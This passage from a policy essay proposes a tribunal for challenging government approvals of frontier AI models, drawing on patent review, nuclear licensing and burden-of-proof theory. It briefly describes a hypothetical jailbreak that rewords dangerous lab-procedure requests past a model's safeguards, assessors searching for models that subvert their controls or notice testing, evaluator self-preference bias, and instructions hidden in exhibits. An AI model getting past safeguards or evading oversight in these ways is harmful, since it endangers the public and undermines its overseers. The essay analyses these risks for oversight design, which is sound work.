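The tribunal's own experts could run the tests instead, on the regulator's copy of the model. The petitioner would submit a plan with the tasks, tools, time limits and scoring rules. The tribunal would cap the number of runs so that nobody could use the procedure to explore a competitor's model at length. The developer should not see the tasks until the runs are over, or it could prepare an explanation for each one.

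Drawing out a model's capabilities often takes practice, so testers who follow someone else's plan may miss a capability that the plan's designer would have found. The petitioner's expert should therefore attend the tests in person and be able to adjust the method between runs, with every change recorded. The expert could take away the scores but not the hazardous transcripts.

### The assessors already inside

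Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have had company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools at Anthropic. This is better access than most petitioners could hope for. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

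In November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

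Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. The staff can read the models' raw written reasoning. They accept no payment. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about unreleased models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

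NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the promise was broken but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

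Access of this kind doesn't let anyone else check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

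A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on 4 December. Writing on its behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, acknowledging the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Protective orders are meant to settle this kind of dispute, but only a body that can compel disclosure can use one.

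An assessor has read the evidence that a petitioner would need, but none of the published terms gives an assessor a right to file, and using confidential findings in a petition could breach its agreement. Even if assessors had a legal right to petition, a company might not invite back one that filed a petition, and companies would have a reason to choose assessors who were unlikely to file.

Assessors would be more useful as witnesses. The tribunal could order them to testify in a closed hearing, and the law could cancel any contract term that stopped them from answering. Assessors take less of a risk when they are required to testify than when they volunteer. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly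 have crossed an early warning threshold. If an approval had depended on that threshold, the tribunal would want to see the private evidence and hear METR explain why.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that concludes that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds must report this to the Under Secretary within seven days. A petition law could require that these reports also go to the tribunal.

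### A petition that turns on a hazardous result

Suppose finding 7 in the approval of a fictional model, Heron 4, states that its safeguards stop at least 99 per cent of requests for help with certain dangerous laboratory procedures. A university biosecurity group finds a way to reword the requests and gets full answers to 46 of 200. The developer replies that mistakes in the answers make them useless.

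The tribunal's experts repeat the 200 requests on the regulator's copy and get 41 full answers. They score them with a government laboratory's classified guide, which explains which mistakes would matter, and judge 30 of the answers usable. That is 15 per cent of the requests, when finding 7 allowed at most 1 per cent, and it decides the case. The tribunal sees everything throughout, and the others see this:

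| Stage | The public | The petitioner | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Finding 7, without the test questions | One lawyer and one expert read the questions in a secure room | The names of those two people, with a chance to object |
| Filing | The finding under challenge and the count of 46 in 200 | Its own wording and the answers, which it files under seal | The wording and the answers, for a small security team |
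| Opening the review | The decision and a short explanation | The same, with a sealed annex for the lawyer and expert | The same, with the sealed annex |
| Developer's response | A summary | The lawyer and expert read how the safeguard works | Its whole response |
| Testing | Nothing until the decision | The expert watches the runs, and a special advocate reads the scoring guide | Its expert watches the runs, and a cleared lawyer reads the guide |
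| Decision | The count of 30 in 200 and the reasons | The lawyer and expert also read the sealed annex | The security team and lawyers also read the sealed annex |

Early access to confidential evidence improves a challenger's petition. For example, if the challenger's expert learns that the regulator tested only direct requests, the challenger can explain why its own result differs.

The developer gets the wording on the day of filing so it can start a repair. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already wants outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish it. A repair should not end the case, because the tribunal still has to decide whether finding 7 was right and whether the repair works.

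Keeping the petitioner quiet is harder. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a court to stop a party from publishing what it had learned through the other side's disclosures, but the party could still publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere. A similar order would not stop the biosecurity group from publishing the wording, because the group found it by itself. The tribunal could require petitioners to promise silence for a fixed period as a condition of filing, and the group might accept in return for a deadline for the tribunal's decision.

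The scoring guide is the hardest evidence to handle because nobody in the group may read it. Before the special advocate reads it, the group's expert explains which mistakes a trained student would notice and correct. The tribunal then gives both sides an unclassified summary explaining that, under the guide, scorers disregard such mistakes. The expert can argue about that principle in the open part of the hearing. Only the advocate, with a cleared technical adviser, can check whether the scorers applied it correctly to the 30 answers.

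## Choosing who decides, and with what expertise

The biosecurity group's petition depended on whether a student could use 30 answers despite the mistakes in them. A judge trained only in law would have to rely on an expert to answer that. The Board's judges are better able to judge technical questions because they are scientists or engineers as well as lawyers.

### The patent judges

Each judge has at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and belongs to a state bar, according to Fish & Richardson's *What is the PTAB and Who are the Judges?* The patent office prefers candidates who have spent 10 to 15 years obtaining patents or litigating them. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the judges after consulting the office's Director.

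Under the statute reproduced in USPTO's *Composition of Board*, the Director chooses at least three judges to hear each review. In practice, Directors have delegated the choice to the chief judge, who has delegated it to an administrative employee. According to Inventors Digest's *How Are PTAB Judges Assigned*, that employee follows a published procedure and tries to match the judges' technical backgrounds to the patent. The Director also picks the chief judge, and named the current one in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Patent Office Chief Names Deshpande as Appeals Board's Top Judge*, 2026).

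The Board had 100 judges in 2011, when Congress created inter partes review. *Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB)* (Deshpande and Kim, 2026) reports 271 judges in 2016, 231 in 2024 and 180 in 2026. *The Incredible Shrinking PTAB* (Crouch, 2026) attributes the recent departures to early retirement and to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

The office could nearly triple the Board's size in five years because it had a profession to recruit from. Patent lawyers normally need a technical education before they can take the office's qualifying exam, so tens of thousands of Americans have both legal and technical training. Their knowledge also stays useful, because the rules on obviousness change slowly and a judge who understood circuits in 2011 still understands them. Thousands of companies own or challenge patents, so the Board can easily replace a judge who once worked for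 one of the parties.

### What an AI tribunal would lack

No profession trains people to be both lawyers and testers of frontier models. The technical knowledge also becomes outdated quickly. Someone who learned to test chatbots in 2023, for example, had no experience with agents that work alone for days.

Conflicts of interest would be even harder to manage. Potential judges would often have the same ties to laboratories as the parties' outside experts, and some would own shares in a laboratory. University researchers may depend on a developer for access to its models. A patent judge can stay out of cases that involve a former client, but if an AI tribunal excluded everyone who had worked for the developer or any of its competitors, it might have nobody left. It could instead make its members sell their shares, bar them for several years from cases about a former employer, and avoid assigning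 two people from the same laboratory to the same case. A former employee of a competitor could then hear a case if both sides knew about the past job.

The tribunal would also need different experts for different petitions. Someone who reads carefully and knows some statistics could decide whether the regulator misread its file. The Heron 4 petition about network attacks needs a security specialist, and the one about laboratory procedures needs a biologist. A list of perhaps 30 part-time members would cover more of these fields than three permanent judges.

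The government has little expertise to spare. Sexton describes CAISI, the testing centre with a $15 million budget, as too small to assess models systematically, and reports that people across the political spectrum agree it has too few staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, spends more than $900 million a year. The fees for filing IPR petitions alone came to at least $25 million in the 2025 fiscal year, since each of the 1,361 petitions cost at least $19,000 to file.

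The tribunal needs its own funding, because testers borrowed from CAISI could end up reviewing their own work and would have less time for new models. A developer must have spent $10 billion on AI to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top class, and a levy of 0.1% of that sum would raise $10 million from each company in the class.

### Where to seat the panel

A panel inside the regulator is the cheapest arrangement, and it lets the regulator learn from its mistakes. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) describes a programme that passes lessons from patent reviews to the examiners and has provided more than 4,200 hours of live training so far. An AI regulator that lost the Heron 4 case could similarly lengthen its tests before the next approval. But Squires, the Director of the patent office, and Duffy, its general counsel, write that examiners, judges and the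 Director must "share a common vision". A petitioner who thinks that vision led to a bad approval may not trust a panel that shares it.

Congress could instead create a tribunal independent of the regulator, as it did for workplace safety, though such a tribunal can still depend on politicians to fill its seats. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration cites employers for breaking its rules, and a three-member commission hears their objections. The commission needs at least two members to decide cases, but it dropped to one in April 2023, and that member's term ended in April 2025.

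Nuclear licensing combines legal and technical judgement more deliberately. Since 1962, federal law has allowed three-member licensing boards, with one member qualified to run hearings, in practice a lawyer, and two with technical or other suitable qualifications. Some technical members serve part-time. The lawyer keeps the procedure fair, while the technical members can question experts directly and notice evasive answers. This arrangement would suit AI well because no panel member would need to master both fields.

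The boards belong to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though, and its commissioners can overturn them. In June 2010 a board was independent enough to refuse the Energy Department's request to withdraw its application for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the Obama administration wanted to abandon. More than a year later, the commissioners announced that they were evenly divided over the decision and told the board to suspend the case because money was running out.

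A fourth possibility is a panel made up only of scientists. In 1974 the Food and Drug Administration approved the sweetener aspartame. A neuroscientist and a consumer lawyer objected, and the agency eventually put their questions to three outside scientists. In 1980 the scientists rejected the claim that aspartame damaged the brain in the way the objectors feared, but advised against approval until further studies had settled whether it caused brain tumours. The following year a new head of the agency disagreed with the scientists and approved aspartame. Their advice was not binding, and neither is an alert from the EU's scientific panel on AI.

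For model approvals, the mix of members used in nuclear licensing looks best, on a panel that has its own budget and is separate from the staff who issue approvals. The panel could still send a narrow question to outside scientists, such as whether a new test measures what the petitioner thinks it does. If it rejects their answer, it should have to explain why in writing.

### AI systems as technical assistants

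A panel with few staff could give an AI system much of the routine checking. The assistant could:

- compare every number in the approval with the developer's file, which might catch an error like the one in OpenAI's system card
- rerun the scoring program on the test records and recalculate the success rates
- search thousands of transcripts for places where the model mentions that someone is testing it

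A clerk can check each of these results against the original documents without trusting the assistant. An assistant's opinion about which side has the better safety argument is much harder to check, and the evidence that current models judge such questions well is poor.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would score at least 60 per cent about one time in 25. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reports a November rerun with newer models, in which two scored near chance and one scored below it. Judging a petition is a different task, but it also requires a sense of which evidence about safety matters, and the newer models showed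 no sign of having one.

The human score is also a good argument for panels of three. If each of three judges had a 77 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 87 per cent of the time. Judges who had all trained at the same laboratory would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

An AI assistant would have its own conflict of interest, because the companies that make the most capable models would often be the developer in the case or its rivals. The bias need not be deliberate. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that some older models rated their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. An assistant might be too lenient towards a safety case that a related model had helped to write. And if the assistant ran on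 a rival's servers, the tribunal would be sending the developer's secrets to a competitor.

The tribunal could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. That would protect the documents, though the model might be less capable and would still have a maker. Two assistants from different companies could also check the same file, and a person could examine every point where they disagree. Before relying on any assistant, the tribunal should plant known errors in an old file and count how many the assistant finds. Both parties should see the assistant's instructions and output so that they can correct any errors. They should also have to file plain text, because a party could hide instructions to the assistant in an exhibit.

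### Who may overrule the judges

In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court limited how independent an expert tribunal can be. Arthrex had lost patent claims to a challenge by its competitor Smith & Nephew, and argued that the patent judges had no constitutional authority to make the final decision. Under the Constitution, the president must nominate the most senior federal officers, with the Senate's consent. Congress may let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers, but someone more senior has to supervise their work. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges, and nobody above them in the executive branch could overturn their decisions.

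The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was unconstitutional. As a remedy, it let the Director, whom the Senate confirms, review the Board's final decisions. In June 2026, Director Squires set aside part of a decision because the panel had not explained why it disagreed with a court about one claim (Esfandiari, 2026, *Squires Vacates-in-Part PTAB Decision Due to Board's Failure to Address Jury Verdict*).

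This kind of control is at least visible. Before *Arthrex*, Directors could influence a case by choosing its judges. The law sets a minimum of three judges but no maximum, and in 2015 a lawyer for the office acknowledged in court that it had changed panels to get the result it wanted.

An AI tribunal inside the executive branch would face the same constitutional rule. The Senate could confirm every member, which would be slow for a list of 30 part-time experts. Otherwise, a Senate-confirmed official must be able to overrule the panel. This should be someone other than the official who approved the model, and the law could require their decision to be public, reasoned and prompt.

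### How the Director took over the gate

The Director has even more control over which petitions the Board hears. In February 2025 Coke Morgan Stewart, then the acting Director, withdrew guidance that had limited the Board's power to refuse petitions for reasons other than their merits. In March she took over those discretionary refusals. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026) lists the "settled expectations" that build up when a patent has been in force for years among her new reasons for refusal.

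Squires went further after the Senate confirmed him. On 17 October 2025, the day the office published its one-and-done proposal, he announced that from 20 October he would also decide whether petitions were strong enough (Crouch, 2025). He would consult at least three judges and then usually issue a summary notice (IPWatchdog, *Squires Takes Over All IPR Institution Decisions in Memo to PTAB Judges*, 2025). By 20 November he had made 90 decisions and refused every petition (Mondaq, *USPTO Updates and Changes Under Director Squires*).

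The figures below combine filings from Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* (2026) with decisions from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). The decisions include a few on post-grant reviews.

| Fiscal year | IPR petitions filed | Reviews opened | Reviews refused | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 1,250 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 1,361 | 616 | 619 | 50% |
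| October 2025 to June 2026 | 355 | 314 | 509 | 38% |

The lowest monthly rates came before Squires took over decisions on the merits. The office opened 24, 20 and 27 per cent of requested reviews in July, August and September 2025, according to JD Supra's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*. The software industry group BSA claims in *Why Patent Policy Matters for Innovation and Competition* that the rate fell to 20 per cent in 2025, but that figure fits August, not the whole year.

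Most refusals were discretionary. In the nine months to June 2026, the Director refused 407 of 681 petitions, or 60 per cent, on discretionary grounds. Of the 416 petitions that received a decision on the merits, 314 went ahead, or 75 per cent, up from 66 per cent in the previous fiscal year. The merits test therefore does not seem to have become stricter, unless the petitions that reached it were much stronger than before.

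Challengers responded by filing far fewer petitions. Unified Patents, a company that files challenges itself, counted 15 IPR petitions in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 113 in fiscal 2025. Many challengers turned to ex parte reexamination, in which they have no say after the request. Those requests made up for only part of the drop, and total filings of all three kinds fell by 27 per cent between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026.

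The effect on lawsuits is less clear. Patent owners filed more suits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* linked this to the new policies. But new suits were down in early 2026, according to Sterne Kessler's *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led to More Patent Litigation* (2026).

### The Director's reasons, and his critics'

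In an open letter from the USPTO (2025), Squires pointed out that the statute gives the decision to open a review to the Director, who answers to the president and the Senate. He also worried that judges who open reviews create work for themselves and so might appear to be "filling [their] own docket", though he allowed that the suspicion might be unfounded. The two-stage process troubled him too, because panels had at one point opened reviews for more than 95 per cent of the petitions the Director let through, perhaps taking the referral as a hint.

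Squires had also told the Senate that he was uneasy about how often the Board cancelled patents. In fiscal 2025, panels rejected every claim they ruled on in 250 of 387 final decisions (65 per cent), according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2025). But the rate should be high if the first stage keeps out weak petitions. Likewise, an AI tribunal that overturned most of the approvals it reviewed might be choosing its cases well.

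Critics object mainly to how Squires made the change. National Law Review's *The USPTO Director De-Delegates* (2025) accuses him of making new rules without giving the public notice or a chance to comment. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argues in *Patent Office's Inter Partes Review Restrictions Violate the Law* (2025) that the restrictions are illegal. But the Federal Circuit's November 2025 ruling in *In re Motorola Solutions* suggests that courts will leave the Director's discretion alone, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). Congress has some leverage because only it can renew the patent office's authority to set fees. McDermott's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* (2026) reports that Representative Darrell Issa was hesitant to do so at a hearing in September 2026.

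On 16 November 2026 Squires gave the merits decisions back to the panels. In their memo, Squires and Duffy praise the judges' work on more than 325 such decisions and say the suspicion of self-interest has no basis in fact. If a panel opens a review, a new panel will now conduct it, which addresses much of the original worry without involving the Director. Squires still decides whether to refuse petitions on discretionary grounds. By September 2026 he was refusing 15 per cent of petitions at that stage, down from about 60 per cent in June 2025, a drop he attributes to petitioners adapting to his criteria. They may also have stopped filing petitions that they expected him to refuse.

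### A gate for model approvals

Congress did not change the patent statute during this period, so petitioners' burden of proof stayed the same. The number of petitions still fell sharply, so a low burden of proof does little to help challengers if one official can refuse to hear their cases.

The official in charge of AI approvals would have stronger reasons to interfere. Opening a review would mean admitting that the official's own department might have cleared a dangerous model. An administration could also open reviews against developers it disliked and refuse them against developers it favored.

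The law should therefore give the decision to a panel that had no part in the approval, drawn by lot from members with the right expertise. It should list the permitted reasons for refusing a petition, such as that it repeats an old one without new evidence, and require the panel to explain which one applies. A petitioner who is refused could ask a second panel to look again. If the first panel missed its deadline, the review would open automatically, so that nobody could block petitions by leaving seats empty. The regulator's lawyers could still argue that a petition was too weak to hear, but they would have to persuade the panel.

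## Setting the burden of proof

Even with a fair panel deciding which reviews to open, the drafter of an AI law who wants a "low burden" has four separate settings to choose:

| Setting | In IPR | A choice that would help developers |
|---|---|---|
| How strong a petition must be to open a review | A reasonable likelihood of success on one claim | More likely than not to succeed |
| Who must prove what | The petitioner proves that a claim is unpatentable | The petitioner proves that the model would cause a catastrophe |
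| The standard for the final decision | Preponderance of the evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
| How far the tribunal defers to the first decision | Hardly at all, unless the office has already considered the same evidence | The tribunal overturns only an unreasonable approval |

A strict choice in one row can undo a generous one in another. Suppose the law tells the panel to uphold any reasonable decision by the regulator. A petitioner who meets the preponderance standard still loses if the panel can see how a competent official could have decided otherwise.

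IPR contains a limited form of this deference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Board may refuse a petition that relies on much the same prior art or arguments that the office has seen before, unless the petitioner shows that the office made a material error. In 2023 the office proposed a definition of material error that would include overlooking a specific passage in the prior art but exclude a judgement on which "reasonable minds can disagree". Under the same rule, an AI tribunal could correct a regulator that missed a failed test, but not one that read about the failure and reasonably thought it unimportant.

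Any such deference should cover only evidence that the regulator discussed in writing. The PREVAIL Act, a bill that would make patents harder to challenge, would require the Board to reject every petition based on material previously "presented" to the office. Critics object that applicants could protect a patent by submitting more documents than an examiner can properly consider. A frontier developer could protect its approval the same way, by attaching a million test transcripts to its application.

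The threshold for accepting a petition has to suit the standard of proof for the final decision. If a petitioner can win by showing a 20 per cent chance that the model is unsafe, requiring a reasonable likelihood of success will stop few petitions. A quick check of the evidence would screen them better. In the Heron 4 petition about network attacks, for example, the tribunal could repeat the one scenario in which the model succeeded in seven of 16 attempts.

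### When the evidence is thin

Suppose a regulator requires that a model succeed in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts at a certain attack. The developer runs 16 attempts, and all of them fail. As in OpenAI's network exercise, 16 failures are too few to show that the model meets the requirement, but they don't show a breach either.

Under an approval procedure like Salvador's, the developer has to prove that its model meets the requirement, so the regulator should refuse approval. But suppose the regulator approves the model by mistake, and an outsider files a petition under IPR's rules. The petitioner now has to prove a breach, and the same 16 failures are not enough to prove one, so the developer wins.

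The gap grows if petitioners face a higher standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Legal Probabilism* suggests reading clear and convincing evidence as a probability of about 75 to 80 per cent. If petitioners had to meet that standard, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe would be too dangerous to approve, but petitioners could not get its approval revoked.

There are good reasons to make the petitioner carry some of the burden. Customers build products on an approved model, and a developer shouldn't have to prove its safety from scratch whenever someone files a petition. But the developer has the model, the records and the staff who could settle the question, so the law could split the burden. The petitioner would first have to prove a specific defect in a finding, for example that the regulator's tests were too few or too short to support it. The developer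 would then have to show that the finding is correct anyway. In the example above, the petitioner would win the first stage with simple arithmetic, and the developer of a safe model could win the second by running a few hundred more attempts.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives sets different burdens of proof for different disputes. The Secretary of Commerce would have to support an emergency order with "adequate evidence". Someone injured in a catastrophe who sued the IVO that assessed the model would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

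The tribunal also needs a rule for missing evidence that should exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the legal scholar Dale Nance that a trial decision should rest on all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation. If a developer could easily have run an obvious test and chose not to, the tribunal should count the missing test against the developer, even where the petitioner has the burden of proof.

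The burden also grows with the number of points the petitioner has to prove. Suppose a petitioner must show that a model can plan an attack and that its safeguards would fail to stop it. If each point is 70 per cent likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent. With a third independent point of the same probability, the chance falls to 34 per cent. A petitioner with decent evidence on every point could therefore lose the case. This is another reason to let petitioners challenge a single numbered finding instead of the general statement that a model is safe.

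### What each mistake costs

The final standard of proof determines which kind of mistake the tribunal makes more often. Let W be the harm from revoking a safe model's approval, M the harm from leaving an unsafe model's approval in place, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is unsafe.

If the tribunal revokes, it makes a mistake only when the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it upholds the approval, it makes a mistake only when the model is unsafe, so the expected cost is p × M. Revoking is cheaper when

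p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (W + M)

If revoking a safe model's approval is as bad as leaving an unsafe model approved, the tribunal should revoke when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 50 per cent, which is the preponderance standard. If leaving an unsafe model approved is four times as bad, the threshold should be 20 per cent. A threshold of 75 per cent makes sense only if a wrongful revocation is three times as bad as leaving an unsafe model approved. Legal theorists apply the same reasoning to criminal trials, where a conviction requires 90 per cent certainty if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

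M, the expected cost of leaving an unsafe model on the market, is much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because most unsafe models will probably not cause one. Suppose an unsafe model has a 2 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of damage before something else forces it off the market. Ignoring any good the model does in the meantime, M is $400 million. If a wrongful revocation costs the developer and its customers $100 million, the threshold for revocation is a 20 per cent probability that the model is unsafe. If it costs them $2 billion, the threshold is 83 per cent. A $2 billion loss is plausible for a leading model with many business customers, so the size of a possible disaster does not by itself justify a low standard of proof.

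A narrower remedy makes W much smaller. The Heron 4 petitioner asked the regulator only for a four-hour limit on sessions for customers who had not proved their identity. If that limit cost $10 million and removed the same danger, a probability of about 2.5 per cent would justify it. The law could therefore set a low standard of proof for adding a condition or ordering a new test, and a higher one for withdrawing the model.

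In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) gives an example of a standard that varies with the stakes: an examiner should want to be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary one. But courts seldom adjust the standard this way. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same criminal standard applies to war crimes and petty theft. A fixed standard is more predictable, and it saves the parties from arguing about the values of W and M in every case. Setting two or three standards in the statute, one for each kind of remedy, would keep most of these advantages.

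The cost rule works best when the tribunal is deciding a question of fact, such as whether a model can carry out a certain attack. The FRONTIER Act bill instead has assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test already takes the stakes into account, since even a 1 per cent chance of disaster could make a model fail. A tribunal that revoked approvals whenever it saw a 20 per cent chance that a model failed the test would count the stakes twice.

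### A hundred contested approvals

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the choice of standard would affect the tribunal's decisions. Outsiders contest the approval of 100 models, 10 of which are unsafe. The tribunal sums up the evidence about each model as a score. Unsafe models score +1 on average and safe ones −1, but the evidence is imperfect, so the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About one safe model in six scores above zero.

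Because safe models outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one, a model is 50 per cent likely to be unsafe only when its score is high enough that an unsafe model is nine times as likely to get it as a safe one. The table gives the average results under three standards and under a system that never revokes anything. Losses are in multiples of W, the loss from one wrongful revocation.

| The tribunal revokes above | Score needed | Unsafe models revoked (of 10) | Safe models revoked (of 90) | Total cost if M = W | Total cost if M = 4W |
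|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.65 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 23 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 18 |
| Never | – | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 40 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the 50 per cent rule does the least total harm of the three. In that case, the 20 per cent rule does so much harm to safe models that it's hardly better than having no petition route. If leaving an unsafe model approved is four times as bad as the other mistake, the 20 per cent rule does the least total harm.

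The public might well judge the tribunal by how often its revocations are correct, and would then prefer the wrong rule. Under the 75 per cent rule, nearly nine in ten revocations are correct, but seven of the ten unsafe models keep their approval. Under the 20 per cent rule, half of the revoked models are safe. Developers would call that a scandal, even if M were four times W and the rule were working as intended.

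Better evidence would help more than a lower standard. If the average scores were +1.5 and −1.5 instead of +1 and −1, the 50 per cent rule would catch 7.8 unsafe models and revoke only 1.2 safe ones. Kaplow similarly argues that the accuracy of the system roughly determines how many mistakes it makes, while the burden of proof determines how they divide between the two kinds. Money for testers could therefore protect both the public and developers, whereas changing the standard helps one and harms the other.

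The example also shows how a tribunal could defer too much. Only 10 of the 100 contested models are unsafe, partly because the regulator has already refused to approve many unsafe models. A tribunal that starts from that figure has already taken the regulator's work into account, so it would count that work twice if it also demanded extra proof out of respect for the regulator's judgement.

### When easy wins attract more petitions

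The analysis so far holds the number of petitions constant across standards of proof, but a lower standard makes weaker cases worth bringing. Kaplow makes this point about private lawsuits, and warns that an extremely low standard would attract all kinds of suits with little merit.

Suppose the 20 per cent rule attracts 400 petitions instead of 100, but still only 10 of the models are unsafe. If the tribunal keeps revoking at the same score, 0.41, it catches the same 7.2 unsafe models and revokes about 31 safe ones. Even if the harm of missing an unsafe model (M) is four times the harm of revoking a safe one (W), the total harm is about 42W, slightly more than the 40W from never revoking.

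A score of 0.41 no longer means a 20 per cent chance that the model is unsafe, because most of the extra petitions are groundless. To restore the 20 per cent probability, the tribunal would have to raise the cut-off to 1.14. It would then revoke the approval of only about 6 safe models, but it would catch 4.4 unsafe ones instead of 7.2, because good petitions would also have to meet the higher cut-off.

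The drafter therefore has to decide whether the law should fix a probability or a strength of evidence. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, explains that many legal rules can take the second form, in which a party wins if its evidence is stronger than a stated threshold. A law that revoked an approval whenever two laboratories had reproduced a dangerous result would work this way. It would be easy to apply, but if the quality of petitions fell, more safe models would lose their approval until somebody amended the law. A rule based on probability would adjust without amendment, provided the panel knew roughly how often petitions of that kind turn out to be right, but in its first years the panel would have little idea.

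Congress could also keep the standard of proof and control the number of petitions in other ways, such as fees, penalties for bad faith, or payment of a successful petitioner's costs. These could discourage hopeless cases without making strong ones harder to prove.

Repeated challenges also make a safe model more likely to lose at least once. At a cut-off of 0.41, a safe model has about an 8 per cent chance of losing any one case. If five outsiders challenge it separately, each with independent evidence, the chance that it loses at least once is about 34 per cent (1 − 0.92⁵). At the 50 per cent rule's cut-off, that chance is about 9 per cent. The developer has to win every case, since a single loss is enough for the challengers. C4IP complains about the same imbalance in patents, where beating one petitioner does not stop the next.

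The PREVAIL Act would deal with part of this. It would generally limit a petitioner to one IPR petition per patent, according to Proskauer's *A New Dawn for Patent Owners*, and estoppel would begin when the petitioner files instead of after the final decision, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *PREVAIL Act Fact Sheet*. Neither change would stop five unconnected challengers from each filing a petition against the same patent.

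The 34 per cent figure is a worst case, because it assumes that the five challengers have unrelated evidence and that each panel ignores what the others heard. If all five used the same jailbreak, the chance of wrongly revoking a safe model would be closer to 8 per cent. If their evidence were independent, the tribunal would do far better to consider it together. A single panel that weighed all five scores and kept the 20 per cent threshold for revocation would wrongly revoke a safe model less than 1 per cent of the time and catch an unsafe one about 98 per cent of the time. Where the tribunal can't hear petitions together, a later panel should count the evidence from earlier failed challenges in the developer's favour. This would protect a safe model without barring challengers with new evidence.

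### How the standard changes what developers do

The cost rule is a way to decide what to do with each model, taking the models as given. But developers will know the standard of proof in advance, and it may change how they build and test. Kaplow's article is mainly about this effect on behavior. He argues that lawyers have set standards of proof for centuries without asking what effects those standards have.

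A court that applies the preponderance standard asks whether the person in front of it probably did wrong. Kaplow wants lawmakers to ask how a slightly lower standard would change people's conduct. It would deter some harmful acts, because people who committed them would be more likely to be punished. It would also lead some people to give up harmless or useful activities for fear of a mistaken judgment, which Kaplow calls chilling. The standard should therefore be lower the more severe and easily deterred the harm is, and higher the more useful activity people would abandon. Kaplow sees no reason for the best standard to be near a 50 per cent probability, and suspects that lawyers like that number largely because no other number is an obvious choice.

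Decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear plant or approving a drug, need a somewhat different analysis, because refusing permission mainly stops the activity itself. Kaplow compares the regulator to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, who considers how common the disease is, what the test shows, and how much harm each mistake would do. This is essentially the cost rule. Kaplow adds that ignoring how common the disease is would be unthinkable in medicine, and that ignoring the equivalent rate in regulation would be just as harmful.

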